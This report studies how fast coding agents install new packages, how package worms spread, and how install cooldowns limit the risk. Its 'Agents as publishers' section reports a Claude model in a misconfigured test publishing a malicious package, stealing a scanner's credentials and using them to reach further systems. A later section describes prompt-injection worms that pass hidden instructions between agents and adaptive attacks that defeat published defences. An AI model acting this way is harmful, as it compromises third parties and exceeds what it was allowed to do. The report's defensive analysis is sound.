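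Developers surveyed in the same study said they prioritized updates of vulnerable packages, with an average agreement of 4.19 out of 5. But their projects that used Dependabot for routine updates merged security fixes no faster than ordinary updates. The median time to merge was 0.18 days for both, and the average was longer for security fixes, at 3.45 days compared with 1.76.

The study's other measure, technical lag, is easy to confuse with N. A dependency's lag is the time from the release of the version in use to the release of the latest version, with negative values counted as zero. A project's lag is the average over its direct dependencies. In 613 npm projects, the mean lag fell from 49 days when they adopted Dependabot to 25 days three months later, though it had already been falling. A lag of zero means that a project has the newest version of everything, whether it installed those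 versions ten minutes or ten days after their release. Only the ten-day wait would have avoided most of the documented attacks.

### Unclaimed package names: first contact within an hour

One experiment with agents recorded how soon somebody ran a newly published package. Many companies' websites carry files called llms.txt or llms-full.txt, which present their documentation in a form that language models can read easily. According to Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 web domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 such files, of which 120, each on a different site, referred to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists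 copying errors, renamed or abandoned packages and documentation made up by an AI among the possible causes.

The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server. A few dozen more contacts followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups. According to Black Hills Information Security's podcast *AI Security Ops*, the first contact came after four minutes. The two accounts are compatible, and even an hour is shorter than most of the documented removal delays.

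The packages also reported the chain of programs that had started each install, and these chains included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. The contacts therefore can't all have come from security scanners, which routinely download new packages. This doesn't establish that an agent made the first contact.

The first contact is an observation of N with a known start and end, but it is the shortest delay among an unknown number of agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each follow such a reference at random, once every 1,000 hours on average. The first will install the package after about an hour, while the median agent will take 29 days. Estimating a typical delay would require the times of all the later contacts and the number of agents that had read the files. The result also concerns new packages that a company's own documentation recommended. Agents may take longer to install a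 poisoned update to a package already in a project's lockfile.

The experiment does show that nobody intervened in those few dozen cases. Derek Banks, one of the podcast's hosts, argues that weaponised packages are an old problem and that existing precautions, such as running the agent in an isolated container, deal with it. Isolation limits what a bad package can reach, but it doesn't change N, because the agent installs the package just as quickly inside the container.

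### Which versions agents put into pull requests

The largest comparison of agents with people is *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, by Singla and three colleagues at Purdue University. They extracted 117,062 dependency changes from 33,596 pull requests written by agents and 6,618 written by people, across 2,807 popular GitHub projects. They checked whether each added or updated package version had a security flaw that was already public at the time.

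Agents chose a known-vulnerable version in 2.46% of cases and people in 1.64%. A fixed version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83% of the people's. The agents' vulnerable choices were also harder to fix. In 37% of them, the nearest fixed version was a new major version, the kind most likely to break existing code, compared with 13% for people. Across all changes, agents introduced 98 more vulnerable dependencies than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

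The study acknowledges that the agents and the people may have been doing different work, which weakens the comparison. The totals suggest that they were, since human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each and agents' pull requests averaged fewer than two. The human sample therefore probably includes far more routine maintenance, which is often done to replace vulnerable versions. That could account for much of the difference in the balance of fixes, but it less obviously explains which versions agents chose when they added or updated a dependency.

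These results are about the patch window. A version with a published flaw has usually been out for some time, so choosing a vulnerable version tends to mean a long N. The study didn't compare the agents' choices with publication dates, so the other 97.5% of the versions they chose could be an hour old or two years old.

Twist and Zhang used the same collection of pull requests as the Purdue study but found that agents add packages much less often. Of 26,760 agent pull requests in four languages, only 1.3% added a new dependency, and 75% of the added dependencies specified a version or a range. The two studies' counts are hard to reconcile, because Twist and Zhang found 2,128 new dependencies, whereas the Purdue figures imply about 24,000 additions by agents in a sample only a quarter larger. The Purdue study covered more package systems, but that alone seems unlikely to explain an elevenfold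 difference. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in just nine of 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests, which looks too low. Both studies searched the text of code changes for patterns, and in at least one of them this method probably misclassified many changes.

Even a correct count of additions would understate installs, because an agent can install a package to try something out and delete it before submitting its work. Agents also often install a project's existing dependencies to run the tests. The agents in this collection date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

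### Agents as publishers

Agents can distribute packages as well as install them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the test's instructions described a simulation, but that a configuration mistake had connected the model to the real internet.

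Fifteen outside systems downloaded the package, according to *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The model hadn't targeted those systems and had no information about them. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installs packages to test them for malware. The scanner ran the code, which stole the company's credentials. The model used those credentials to get into more of the company's systems. PyPI later removed the package automatically.

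Scanners are designed to be among the first to install a new package, so a malicious package can easily steal any real credentials they hold. Their downloads also distort the figures for other attacks, because a registry's download count for a malicious version includes scanners and mirrors as well as the developers, build servers and agents that people usually assume it represents.

An organisation whose agents can publish packages should log every upload as well as every install. Each upload entry should include the time, the account and the packages that were already installed on the agent's machine. Suppose an agent installs a bad package at 10:00 and publishes an infected version of the organisation's own library at 10:10. The infected library has a separate removal delay, which starts at 10:10. Even if the registry removes the original package at 10:15, the library stays available until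 somebody finds it too.

### What nobody has measured

The most important gap in the data is the distribution of agents' adoption delays. The available figures cover the number of installs, the versions in pull requests and the fastest response to a few new packages. They don't include the share of new releases that agents install within an hour, three hours or a day, which one would compare with D.

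A first estimate could use existing data. The Purdue researchers have already extracted the package and, where the manifest names one, the version for each change. Somebody could look up when each exact version was released and subtract that from the time of the pull request. This would somewhat overestimate the delay, because an agent usually installs a package before it opens the pull request, and would leave out installs that never reached a pull request.

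Registries could see much more, since every download from them passes through their servers. npm and pip identify themselves when they request a package and mark requests from build services that they recognise. But an agent on a developer's laptop normally sends the same identification as the developer would. Companies that run their own proxies can tell agents' requests from developers', but they have little reason to publish the results.

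There are no figures for how long AI agents take to publish a package after installing a new dependency, or for how many of the machines they work on hold the credentials needed to publish one.

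## Using worm models to estimate how fast a bad package spreads

Removing a malicious version from a registry stops further installs from there, but a package worm may already have published copies of itself in other packages. The outbreak grows if each infected publisher (a person or organisation whose publishing credentials the worm has stolen) infects more than one other on average. Epidemiologists model diseases this way, and in the early 2000s computer scientists applied the same kind of model to worms that attacked servers directly, without anyone having to install anything.

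### The logistic model, Code Red and Slammer

In July 2001 the worm Code Red infected almost 360,000 web servers in 14 hours. Each infected server tried random internet addresses and took over any vulnerable server it found. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the spread with one equation:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, t is the time in hours, and K is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the start. As the outbreak grows, more of the random attempts hit machines that already have the worm, so the rate per infected machine falls from K to K × (1 − a). The solution is an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve:

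a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

T is the time when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. Well before T, growth is almost exponential, and the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2 / K hours, or about 0.69/K. The model assumes that any machine can infect any other, that K is the same for every machine, and that nobody repairs a machine during the outbreak.

For Code Red, Staniford and colleagues fitted a K of 1.8 per hour, a doubling time of 23 minutes. At that rate, a worm that starts on one server needs about seven hours to reach half of 360,000 servers. The real outbreak took about as long. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) gives a start time of around 10:00 UTC, and the curve fitted by Staniford and colleagues reaches its midpoint at 16:54.

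K also rises with the number of vulnerable machines, because random attempts are more likely to find one. Code Red stopped itself at midnight UTC and started again on 1 August, this time with a K of about 0.7 and a doubling time of about an hour. The code was the same, so Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in the meantime.

Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database servers in January 2003, was far faster. The whole worm fitted into one data packet, and an infected machine could send packets without waiting for replies. In *Slammer Worm Dissection*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) fitted a K of 6.7 per minute, which gives a doubling time of 6.2 seconds. The same researchers' report *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) gives 8.5 seconds. *Slammer Worm Dissection* also gives Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes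 instead of 23. Even for these well-recorded outbreaks, estimates of K differ by roughly 40% to 60%.

Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The logistic curve fitted the worm's spread closely until its traffic clogged the networks and growth levelled off. Many administrators began blocking that traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but came too late to prevent infections.

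### Adding clean-up and reaction time

The logistic model leaves out what people do during an outbreak. On the day of Code Red, administrators cleaned infected servers, patched vulnerable ones and blocked the worm's traffic. The traffic also overloaded some routers, which slowed the worm down. Zou and colleagues added both effects in what they called the two-factor model. Its central equation can be written as:

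dI/dt = β × S × I − γ × I

I is the number of machines spreading the worm, S is the number still vulnerable, β is the infection rate, and γ is the rate at which people clean or disconnect infected machines. S falls as the worm infects machines and as people patch them, and β falls as congestion grows. The outbreak grows only while βS is greater than γ, that is, while the average infected machine infects more than one other before someone cleans or disconnects it. That average, βS/γ, is the reproduction number. With the values that Zou and colleagues chose for Code Red, it starts at 16.

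The two-factor model explains why Code Red's scanning declined in the last hours before midnight, when more than 150,000 of some 350,000 infected servers had already stopped scanning. It also implies that the worm had reached only about 60% of vulnerable servers by 19:00 UTC, whereas Staniford and colleagues believed it had reached nearly all of them. But the 60% figure comes from the model, and Zou and colleagues adjusted five parameters to fit the data.

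In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red to estimate how quickly defenders would have had to react using two containment methods. Blacklisting blocks each infected machine's address after somebody identifies the machine. Content filtering recognises the worm's code and blocks every copy at once. Even if the whole internet took part, defenders had to blacklist each machine within 20 minutes of its infection to keep the worm below 1% of vulnerable machines. With content filtering, they had two hours from the start of the outbreak.

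The 20-minute figure comes from the simulation's settings. Each infected machine tried ten addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion. Vulnerable machines held 360,000 of those addresses, so finding one took about 20 minutes on average. If blacklisting takes less time than that, the average infected machine infects fewer than one other and the outbreak dies out.

Defenders have less time to stop faster worms. To limit infections to 10% against a worm that tries 100 addresses a second, they had to start blacklisting within three minutes or filtering within 18. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering had to start within two minutes. Gaps in coverage also let worms spread. When the 100 best-connected network operators filtered traffic, they covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but a worm trying 100 addresses a second still reached at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however fast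 the reaction.

A package registry can remove poisoned versions one at a time, which resembles blacklisting, or reject every upload that contains the worm's known code, which resembles content filtering. Likhith found the same main payload throughout the packages infected in the ChainDrop outbreak of August 2026, so the second method could have worked against much of it. An attacker can defeat such a filter by making each copy of the worm different.

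### Why packages spread a worm differently

A package worm has to wait for somebody to install it, unlike Code Red, which searched for machines to infect. Crandell (2026), in *Graph the Planet*, describes how Shai-Hulud 2.0, a package worm of November 2025, spread. When the worm found an npm publishing token, it published infected versions of every package the token could change. It raised only the last part of the version number so that projects' version ranges would accept the new release.

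Most infections do not spread the worm further, because most machines hold no publishing credentials. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) describes about 24,000 files in which the worm had recorded details of an infected system, about half of them unique. Datadog counted just 796 poisoned packages, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Only 23% of the infections were on developers' machines, and many of the others were on build servers. A build server without a publishing token can still leak passwords, but the worm cannot use it to poison more packages.

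The spread also depends on a few heavily used packages. Two packages, one from the software company Postman and one from the AsyncAPI project, caused more than 60% of the Shai-Hulud 2.0 infections. Wiz found that only about 230 of the nearly 800 affected packages had any other packages depending on them, and only 18 had 100 or more. *Original Sin of npm* found that a small number of packages similarly pass ordinary security flaws on to a disproportionately large number of others.

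Most installs go through a registry or a copy of it, so the registry can stop most new infections by removing the malicious package. No single organisation could do that against Code Red, which spread directly from one server to another.

### A reproduction number for package worms

Suppose a worm steals one publisher's credentials and poisons k packages, each of which stays available for D hours, the removal delay. During that time, publishers that the worm has not yet reached install each package at an average rate of λ per hour. The worm then infects k × λ × D new publishers. Some publishers may use a cooldown, a setting that refuses versions younger than a chosen age. If a share c of them have a cooldown longer than D, the reproduction number is:

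R = k × λ × D × (1 − c)

The first part, k × λ × (1 − c), is the number of new infections per infected publisher per hour, which is K in the logistic model. Multiplying this rate by the time available gives R. The 20-minute limit for blacklisting comes from the same calculation.

The values in this table are illustrative. A λ of 0.05 means a poisoned package reaches a new publisher every 20 hours on average.

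| Situation | k | λ | D | c | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.05 | 3 hours | 0 | 1.5 |
| Agents triple λ | 10 | 0.15 | 3 hours | 0 | 4.5 |
| Agents triple λ, but removal takes half an hour | 10 | 0.15 | 0.5 hours | 0 | 0.75 |
| Agents triple λ, but 80% of publishers have a long enough cooldown | 10 | 0.15 | 3 hours | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Either faster removal or widespread cooldowns would be enough to stop the growth in this example, and together they would bring R down to 0.15. When R is below 1, infections can still occur, but each outbreak stays small. For each publisher that the attacker compromises directly, an average of 1/(1 − R) publishers are compromised in total, which is four at an R of 0.75 and ten at 0.9.

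When R is above 1, λ also affects how much time people have to respond. Only publishers infected in the last D hours still have poisoned packages available, so the early growth rate r satisfies r = k × λ × (1 − c) × (1 − e^(−rD)). At the starting point, the number of infected publishers doubles about every two hours and 23 minutes. After agents triple λ, it doubles every 28 minutes, which is five times as fast even though R has only tripled. This assumes that the worm publishes its copies immediately after stealing a credential.

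Coding agents may raise λ by less than they raise the number of installs. If 100 machines an hour newly install a poisoned package, and one in 2,000 of them holds the credentials of a publisher not yet infected, λ is 0.05. If agents triple these installs by working on developers' own machines, with access to the same credentials, λ could triple. Agents that work in isolated environments without publishing credentials add installs but leave λ unchanged. Nobody has counted how many of the agents' machines can publish packages, so the agents' effect on λ is unknown.

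The share of publishers that must wait follows from setting R to 1. If R is the reproduction number without any cooldowns, growth stops once c exceeds:

c = 1 − 1/R

This threshold is 33% for an R of 1.5 and 78% for an R of 4.5. Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate the share of a population that must be immune to stop a disease. As with vaccination, people who take no precautions benefit too, because fewer of the packages they install become infected.

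In practice, c and D affect each other. A publisher with a one-hour cooldown counts towards c if removal takes half an hour, but not if it takes three hours, so faster removal can lower R by both shortening D and raising c. When removal takes three hours, the formula slightly overstates the spread through such publishers, because their cooldown still protects them for the first hour. However, if detection depends on users noticing something wrong, widespread waiting could make D longer.

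It also matters which publishers wait. If 80% of them have a cooldown but the other 20% do half of the installing, the cooldowns cover only half of the risk. In the example with agents, R would then be 2.25 instead of 0.9. Publishers who let agents install many packages without a cooldown could easily be such a minority.

### Testing the formula on ChainDrop

ChainDrop is a useful test because Likhith recorded when the worm reached each group of packages. After the attacker poisoned the keyv maintainer's 11 packages, the worm spread to 433 others. Of these, 407 belonged to 14 namespaces, which are prefixes such as @picsart that group one owner's packages. The other 26 had no namespace.

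If each namespace counts as one publisher, k ranged from 1 to 141, with a mean of 29 and a median of 6.5. Some companies probably own more than one namespace, so counting by company would raise the mean. The total is also uncertain. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* (2026) reports that the security company Aikido counted at least 868 packages, about twice as many as Likhith found. D also varied widely, as described earlier. λ is harder to estimate because the records show when the worm republished each package but not which install gave it the credentials.

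The outbreak did not keep doubling at its early rate. The attacker published the malicious keyv at 09:35 UTC, and 64 minutes later the worm had reached at least eight other namespaces. Growth from one publisher to nine in that time is a doubling about every 20 minutes. At that pace, there would have been more than 2,000 infected publishers by 13:20. Instead, at most six more namespaces followed, along with the 26 packages outside any namespace, so the total was between about 15 and 40 publishers.

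The most likely explanation is that keyv and its sister packages infected many of these publishers directly. Three of the original packages each had about 150 million weekly downloads. The packages the worm reached later included many companies' design systems and development kits, which probably had far fewer outside users. npm also started removing the original packages at 10:39. The reproduction number may therefore have been well above 10 for the first publisher and close to zero for most of the others.

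Dividing the number of infections the worm caused by the number of infected publishers would hide this pattern. If 15 publishers were infected and the attacker compromised only the first directly, the worm caused the other 14, an average of 0.93 per publisher. Any outbreak that starts with one publisher and then ends has an average just below 1, however fast it grew at first. A useful estimate of R has to be based on the early infections and a record of who infected whom.

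An average R is also a poor guide to what a single attack will do. An R of 1.5 could mean that one publisher in 100 infects 150 others while the other 99 infect nobody. Most attacks would then end immediately, but one that reached that publisher would be very large. Chance matters even when all machines are alike. In the simulations for *Internet Quarantine*, a worm like Code Red reached an average of 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours, but 80% in the worst 5% of runs. For package worms, protecting the credentials of the few publishers with heavily used packages probably reduces the risk more than raising c by adding the same number of randomly chosen publishers.

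At the other extreme, a worm of the same family appeared in October 2026 in the little-used development kit of Tensorlake, which provides isolated environments for AI agents. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, reports that the package had about 12,000 weekly downloads, or roughly 71 an hour, and that researchers flagged the malicious version within minutes. Even if one download in 500 reached a new publisher and removal took an hour, the package would infect only 0.14 publishers on average. This version of the worm also skipped most build servers.

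### Where the formula breaks down

The order in which packages become infected can give a false picture of the spread. During Shai-Hulud 2.0, packages from AsyncAPI came first, followed by those from the analytics company PostHog at 04:11 UTC and from Postman at 05:09, according to CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack*. Crandell explains that the attacker had broken into PostHog separately, through a flaw in one of its automated GitHub workflows, so PostHog was another starting point. Reading the sequence as a worm moving from one publisher to the next about once an hour would count PostHog as AsyncAPI's victim and make R look too high.

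The formula also assumes that a package stops causing infections once the registry removes it. This was largely true at first. The worm uploaded stolen data to new public GitHub repositories, at one point creating about 1,000 every 30 minutes. The pace dropped sharply after the PostHog, Postman and AsyncAPI packages were cleaned up between 09:30 and 11:46 UTC. But a week later, Wiz counted more than 200 new repositories in just over 12 hours.

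Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* traced over 90% of the late infections to one malicious editor extension from AsyncAPI. The Open VSX marketplace removed version 1.0.1 on 26 November and went back to 1.0.0. Editors with 1.0.1 installed had no newer version to update to, so they kept running it. AsyncAPI's security contact heard about the problem from Wiz only on 23 December. For those machines, the infectious period was several weeks longer than D.

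Stolen credentials can outlast the package too. A week after the outbreak began, over 60% of the npm tokens that Wiz found in the leaked data still worked. Anyone who had copied one could publish another malicious version and start a new exposure window. The two-factor model handles this better because γ measures how quickly people clean up infected machines. For a package worm, a similar rate would have to include the time until someone revokes the stolen credentials.

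Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports that the May 2026 wave reached more than 400 packages and no longer needed npm installs to spread. ChainDrop could also run when a developer opened an infected project in a code editor. A cooldown on new package versions would not prevent these infections. λ also excludes them, so an estimate based on install logs alone would be too low.

Unit 42 (2026), the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that copies of the ChainDrop worm could use GitHub credentials stolen from other victims. The formula does not account for this sharing because it treats each infected publisher as a separate source with access only to its own packages. If copies share credentials, cleaning up one machine may not stop the worm from using the credentials it stole there.

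### Instructions that spread between AI agents

Researchers have also built worms that consist of text instead of software. An AI agent reads an instruction hidden in a message or document, follows it and passes it on to other agents. These worms can spread without a package registry or publishing credentials, but the reproduction number applies to them in the same way.

Morris II, an early demonstration from 2024, spread instructions by email between AI assistants, which also leaked data. Another early study, Prompt Infection, showed instructions passing between agents in a single system. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that both relied on hand-built attacks and direct messages, and that nothing persisted between sessions. Its own worm spread between different agent platforms through files that the agents kept.

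*AgentWorm* (2026) measured how often such instructions passed from one agent to the next in an isolated test environment, using five language models. The reproduction number, R, is this success rate multiplied by the number of other agents that each infected agent contacts. If half of all contacts led to infection, five contacts per agent would give an R of 2.5. With one contact per agent, R would be 0.5 and the instructions would die out.

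The researchers expect slower spread outside the laboratory, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and some operators limit which commands an agent can run or which files it can change. But malicious instructions could still spread through many systems. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 academic designs for financial trading with language models and found that ten pass free text between agents.

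According to the same study, existing defences reduce the success rate per contact but don't bring it to zero. A partial reduction can still stop an outbreak. With five contacts per agent, for example, R falls below 1 once fewer than 20% of contacts lead to infection. Attackers who adapt to a defence are a harder problem. The study cites tests in which adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%. At 90%, two contacts per agent are enough for an R of 1.8.

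These experiments are separate from the package outbreaks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* stresses that Shai-Hulud 2.0 was ordinary executable malware and is not evidence of an epidemic spreading through language models. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) distinguishes its own experiments, in which a model carried out the attack and spread from machine to machine across a test network, from Morris II and similar work, in which the language model is mainly the target or the route.

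## Choosing how long to wait before installing

A cooldown is a setting that makes a package manager or update bot refuse versions younger than a chosen age, C. The adoption delay, N, then cannot fall below C, however quickly a person or an agent asks for a new version. If the registry removes a malicious version before it reaches age C, the user never receives it. The cooldown also delays every harmless improvement, including security fixes unless the tool exempts them.

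### How a cooldown selects a version

The resolver is the part of a package manager that decides which version of each package to install. It chooses from a list of the package's versions and their publication times. A cooldown removes versions published too recently from this list before the resolver chooses.

Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) gives an example with uv, a Python package manager. A project uses LiteLLM 1.80.2 and accepts any later version below 2. Version 1.80.6 is three weeks old, and version 1.80.8, published yesterday, is malicious. An ordinary update installs 1.80.8. With a one-week cooldown, uv updates the project to 1.80.6 instead. Willison (2026) tried the equivalent option in pip on Willison's own tool, LLM. With a minimum age of four days, pip skipped the newest version, which was three days old, and installed the previous one.

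Sometimes no version is old enough, because the package is brand new or the project requires an exact version that came out an hour ago. A strict cooldown then makes the install fail, while a loose one installs the new version anyway. pnpm 11 has a loose one-day cooldown by default. According to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*, it is loose for backward compatibility and becomes strict once the user sets an age explicitly, even if that age is also one day. Santos-Grueiro therefore advises users to set the age themselves.

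The loose form usually gives the same result as the strict one for an established package with plenty of older versions. It doesn't protect against an entirely new malicious package, because every version is too young. In the experiment with unclaimed package names, a company's machine ran a newly published package within an hour, and a loose one-day wait would not have prevented that. According to the release notes for pnpm 11.1.3, when pnpm lets a young version through, it also adds that version to the project's list of exceptions. Anyone who shares the project's settings will then accept it too.

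Lockfiles can create another gap by carrying a recently published version from a machine without a cooldown to a machine with one. Since version 11.1.3, pnpm has closed this gap for users who set the minimum age themselves by rechecking the lockfile's entries and stopping the install if any are too new.

The check also needs a publication time, which some private registries and mirrors don't supply. By default, pnpm installs undated packages without a wait, though users can configure it to block them. uv blocks undated packages, so Semgrep had to add exceptions for packages from a registry that didn't provide upload times.

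### Current settings and defaults

Several tools introduced a default wait in 2026. pnpm added one in version 11. In May, Yarn (2026), another JavaScript package manager, announced a one-day wait for new projects. In July, GitHub set a three-day wait for its update bot, Dependabot (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*). npm's own tool has no wait unless the user chooses one, according to JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*, a support page from mid-2026.

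| Tool | Setting | Default | If no version is old enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | `min-release-age`, in days | Off | The install fails |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge`, in minutes | 1,440 (one day) since pnpm 11 | pnpm takes a younger version, or fails if the user set the age |
| Yarn | `npmMinimalAgeGate` | One day for new projects since Yarn 4.15 | The install fails |
| uv | `exclude-newer`, as a duration or a date | Off | The install fails |
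| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to`, for example `P4D` for four days | Off | The install fails |
| Dependabot | `cooldown`, in days | Three days since July 2026 | Dependabot opens no pull request |

An agent that uses npm, pip or uv therefore has no cooldown unless somebody has set one. Dependabot's wait covers only the pull requests that Dependabot opens, so an agent that runs npm's install command in the same project can still get a version published minutes ago. Even a project's own setting may not cover every install. For tools that a developer installs outside any project, uv needs the wait set in a separate environment variable, `UV_EXCLUDE_NEWER`.

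Most of these tools let users exempt packages, such as those a company publishes for its own use. Exempting a whole package also lets in its future versions, including any malicious ones. Semgrep used a narrower exemption for a package it had installed less than a week after release. It set a fixed cut-off date for that package in uv, so uv kept the version already in use and blocked later releases.

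pnpm's documentation justifies its setting by saying that registries remove most malicious releases "within an hour". That may be true of the many obscure packages that scanners catch every day. In the well-documented attacks on popular packages, D was usually longer, and Santos-Grueiro's median was 3.1 hours. A user who took the statement literally and set a one-hour wait would have had little protection against those attacks.

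### How much each extra day keeps out

Santos-Grueiro calculated how many of the 41 reconstructed malicious releases a strict cooldown would have kept out. A one-day wait would have stopped 36, missing four releases of eslint-config-prettier and one of @rspack/core. A seven-day wait would have stopped 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown, so the wait needed to stop it is also unknown. No release with a known removal time lasted longer than 2.5 days, so a three-day wait would have stopped the same 40.

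The count of 36 is a minimum because only the latest possible removal time is known for many releases. When attacks are counted instead of releases, a one-day wait is enough in 10 of the 12 cases. If those 12 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 52% to 98%.

The results are less favourable in Santos-Grueiro's larger collection from GitHub's advisory database. Judged by advisory dates, which often lag removal, a one-day wait covers 76% of the malicious versions. Extending the wait to seven days covers another 7%, and extending it to 30 days covers a further 7%. In both datasets, the first day matters most.

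pnpm's optional rule against releases with weaker publication records would have flagged all five malicious releases that a one-day wait misses, so the two settings together would have stopped all 41. This result is fragile, because the five releases came from the only two attacks where Santos-Grueiro had to infer that the malicious releases lacked the usual records. Attackers could also have avoided the rule with 15 of the 17 releases it flags by adding such records themselves.

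A cooldown can also make pnpm's publication check ineffective. pnpm lets users skip the check for releases older than a chosen cut-off. If the cut-off is no longer than the cooldown, every release that has passed the cooldown also skips the check. Santos-Grueiro found this mistake in 157 of the 588 public projects that had set both a cut-off and a cooldown.

### What early adopters chose

Tanaka and colleagues trace the practice of waiting to 2019, when the update bot Renovate added a delay for reliability rather than security. npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it. Dependabot added its cooldown in July 2025 to defend against malicious releases.

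Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub projects that had Dependabot set up. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had adopted a cooldown. No project abandoned cooldowns altogether, and the few removals were mostly due to technical problems, such as Dependabot failing to open pull requests.

A project can configure Dependabot separately for each package system it uses. Of the 251 such configurations that still had a cooldown at the end of the study, 97.2% set one general delay, and in 64.3% of those the delay was seven days. The general delays ranged from two to 42 days. The general delay rose from three or four days to seven in six configurations and fell in none.

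This agreement is weak evidence that seven days is the best choice. Of the 75 projects that gave security as their only reason, 43 were responding to a warning from an automated checker such as zizmor, whose default threshold is seven days. Tanaka and colleagues say their data do not show that either seven days or Dependabot's later default of three is optimal.

Dependabot can also apply different delays to major, minor and patch releases, which differ in how much they are supposed to change. Fewer than 10% of the configurations used this feature, and among those the median delay was 21 days for major releases and three for patches. Waiting longer for major releases makes sense because they are the most likely to break existing code. It makes less sense as a defense against worms, since Shai-Hulud 2.0 published its infected versions as patch releases, which would have had the shortest delay.

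A small configuration mistake can silently disable a cooldown. One project's Dependabot file used `default: 4` instead of the correct `default-days: 4`. The file appeared to set a four-day wait, but Dependabot applied none.

### A cost model for the wait

*Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* (Savio, 2026) argues that for most organisations a long wait does more harm than good. Savio's reason is that it delays fixes for known flaws many times a year, while the attack it prevents is rare. The argument rests on a cost model with these inputs:

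| Input | Savio's value |
|---|---|
| Newly disclosed flaws in the packages a service uses | 25 a year |
| Time to fix a flaw without a cooldown (L) | 1 day |
| Malicious releases the service could plausibly adopt | 0.1 a year |
| Adoption delay without a cooldown (N₀) | Anywhere from 0 to 7 days, equally likely |
| Removal delay (D) | Half of attacks average half a day, 30% average three days, and 20% average 60 days |

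The model measures costs in flaw-days, where one flaw-day is a day of running software with one known flaw. If a compromise costs as much as X flaw-days, the total yearly cost of a wait of C days is:

25 × max(C, L) + 0.1 × P(max(C, N₀) < D) × X

The first part is the cost of late fixes. Each flaw stays open for one day or C days, whichever is longer. The second part is the cost of attacks, where P is the probability that the service installs a malicious release before the registry removes it, and max(C, N₀) is the adoption delay once the cooldown applies.

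An eight-day wait raises the service's flaw-days from 25 to 200 a year and lowers P from 0.341 to 0.196. It therefore adds 175 flaw-days a year and prevents 0.1 × (0.341 − 0.196) = 0.0145 compromises a year, or one every 69 years. The wait is worthwhile only if one compromise does more harm than 175 / 0.0145, or about 12,000, flaw-days.

Savio says that most teams are "nowhere near" that figure, but the model doesn't estimate what a flaw-day costs. If a compromise costs $1 million, an eight-day wait is worthwhile when a flaw-day costs less than about $83. Alternatively, if an attacker who exploits a known flaw does the same damage as a malicious package, the wait is worthwhile when the chance of exploitation is below one in 12,000 per flaw per day. Many flaws sit in parts of a package that a given service never uses, so it isn't clear that the average chance is higher than that.

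A one-day wait adds no delay in this model, because the service takes a day to install fixes anyway. Savio accepts a one-day wait and objects to longer ones, but recommends much longer waits when the stakes are high. The recommended wait is 14 days if one compromise is considered as harmful as 100,000 flaw-days, and 90 days if it is considered as harmful as a million.

### The same model for a coding agent

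Savio's service updates weekly, so by the time it installs a new release, the registry has often removed it if it was malicious. An agent that fetches the latest version for each task has no such head start. To apply the model to an agent that installs one hour after release, only N₀ has to change. The probability that a malicious release is still available t days after publication is:

P(D > t) = 0.5 × e^(−2t) + 0.3 × e^(−t/3) + 0.2 × e^(−t/60)

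One hour is 0.042 days, which gives 0.460 + 0.296 + 0.200 = 0.956. The table shows the same sum for longer waits, assuming the agent installs the release as soon as the cooldown allows.

| Time of installation | Attacks found in half a day on average | Found in three days on average | Found in 60 days on average | Chance of being hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (no wait) | 0.460 | 0.296 | 0.200 | 0.96 |
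| 1 day | 0.068 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.48 |
| 3 days | 0.001 | 0.110 | 0.190 | 0.30 |
| 8 days | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.175 | 0.20 |

An eight-day wait now prevents 0.1 × (0.956 − 0.196) = 0.076 compromises a year, or one every 13 years. The delay to fixes still adds 175 flaw-days, so the break-even falls to 175 / 0.076, or about 2,300 flaw-days per compromise, roughly a fifth of the figure for weekly updates. With an eight-day wait, the agent has the same risk as the weekly updater, because the wait removes the whole effect of the agent's speed.

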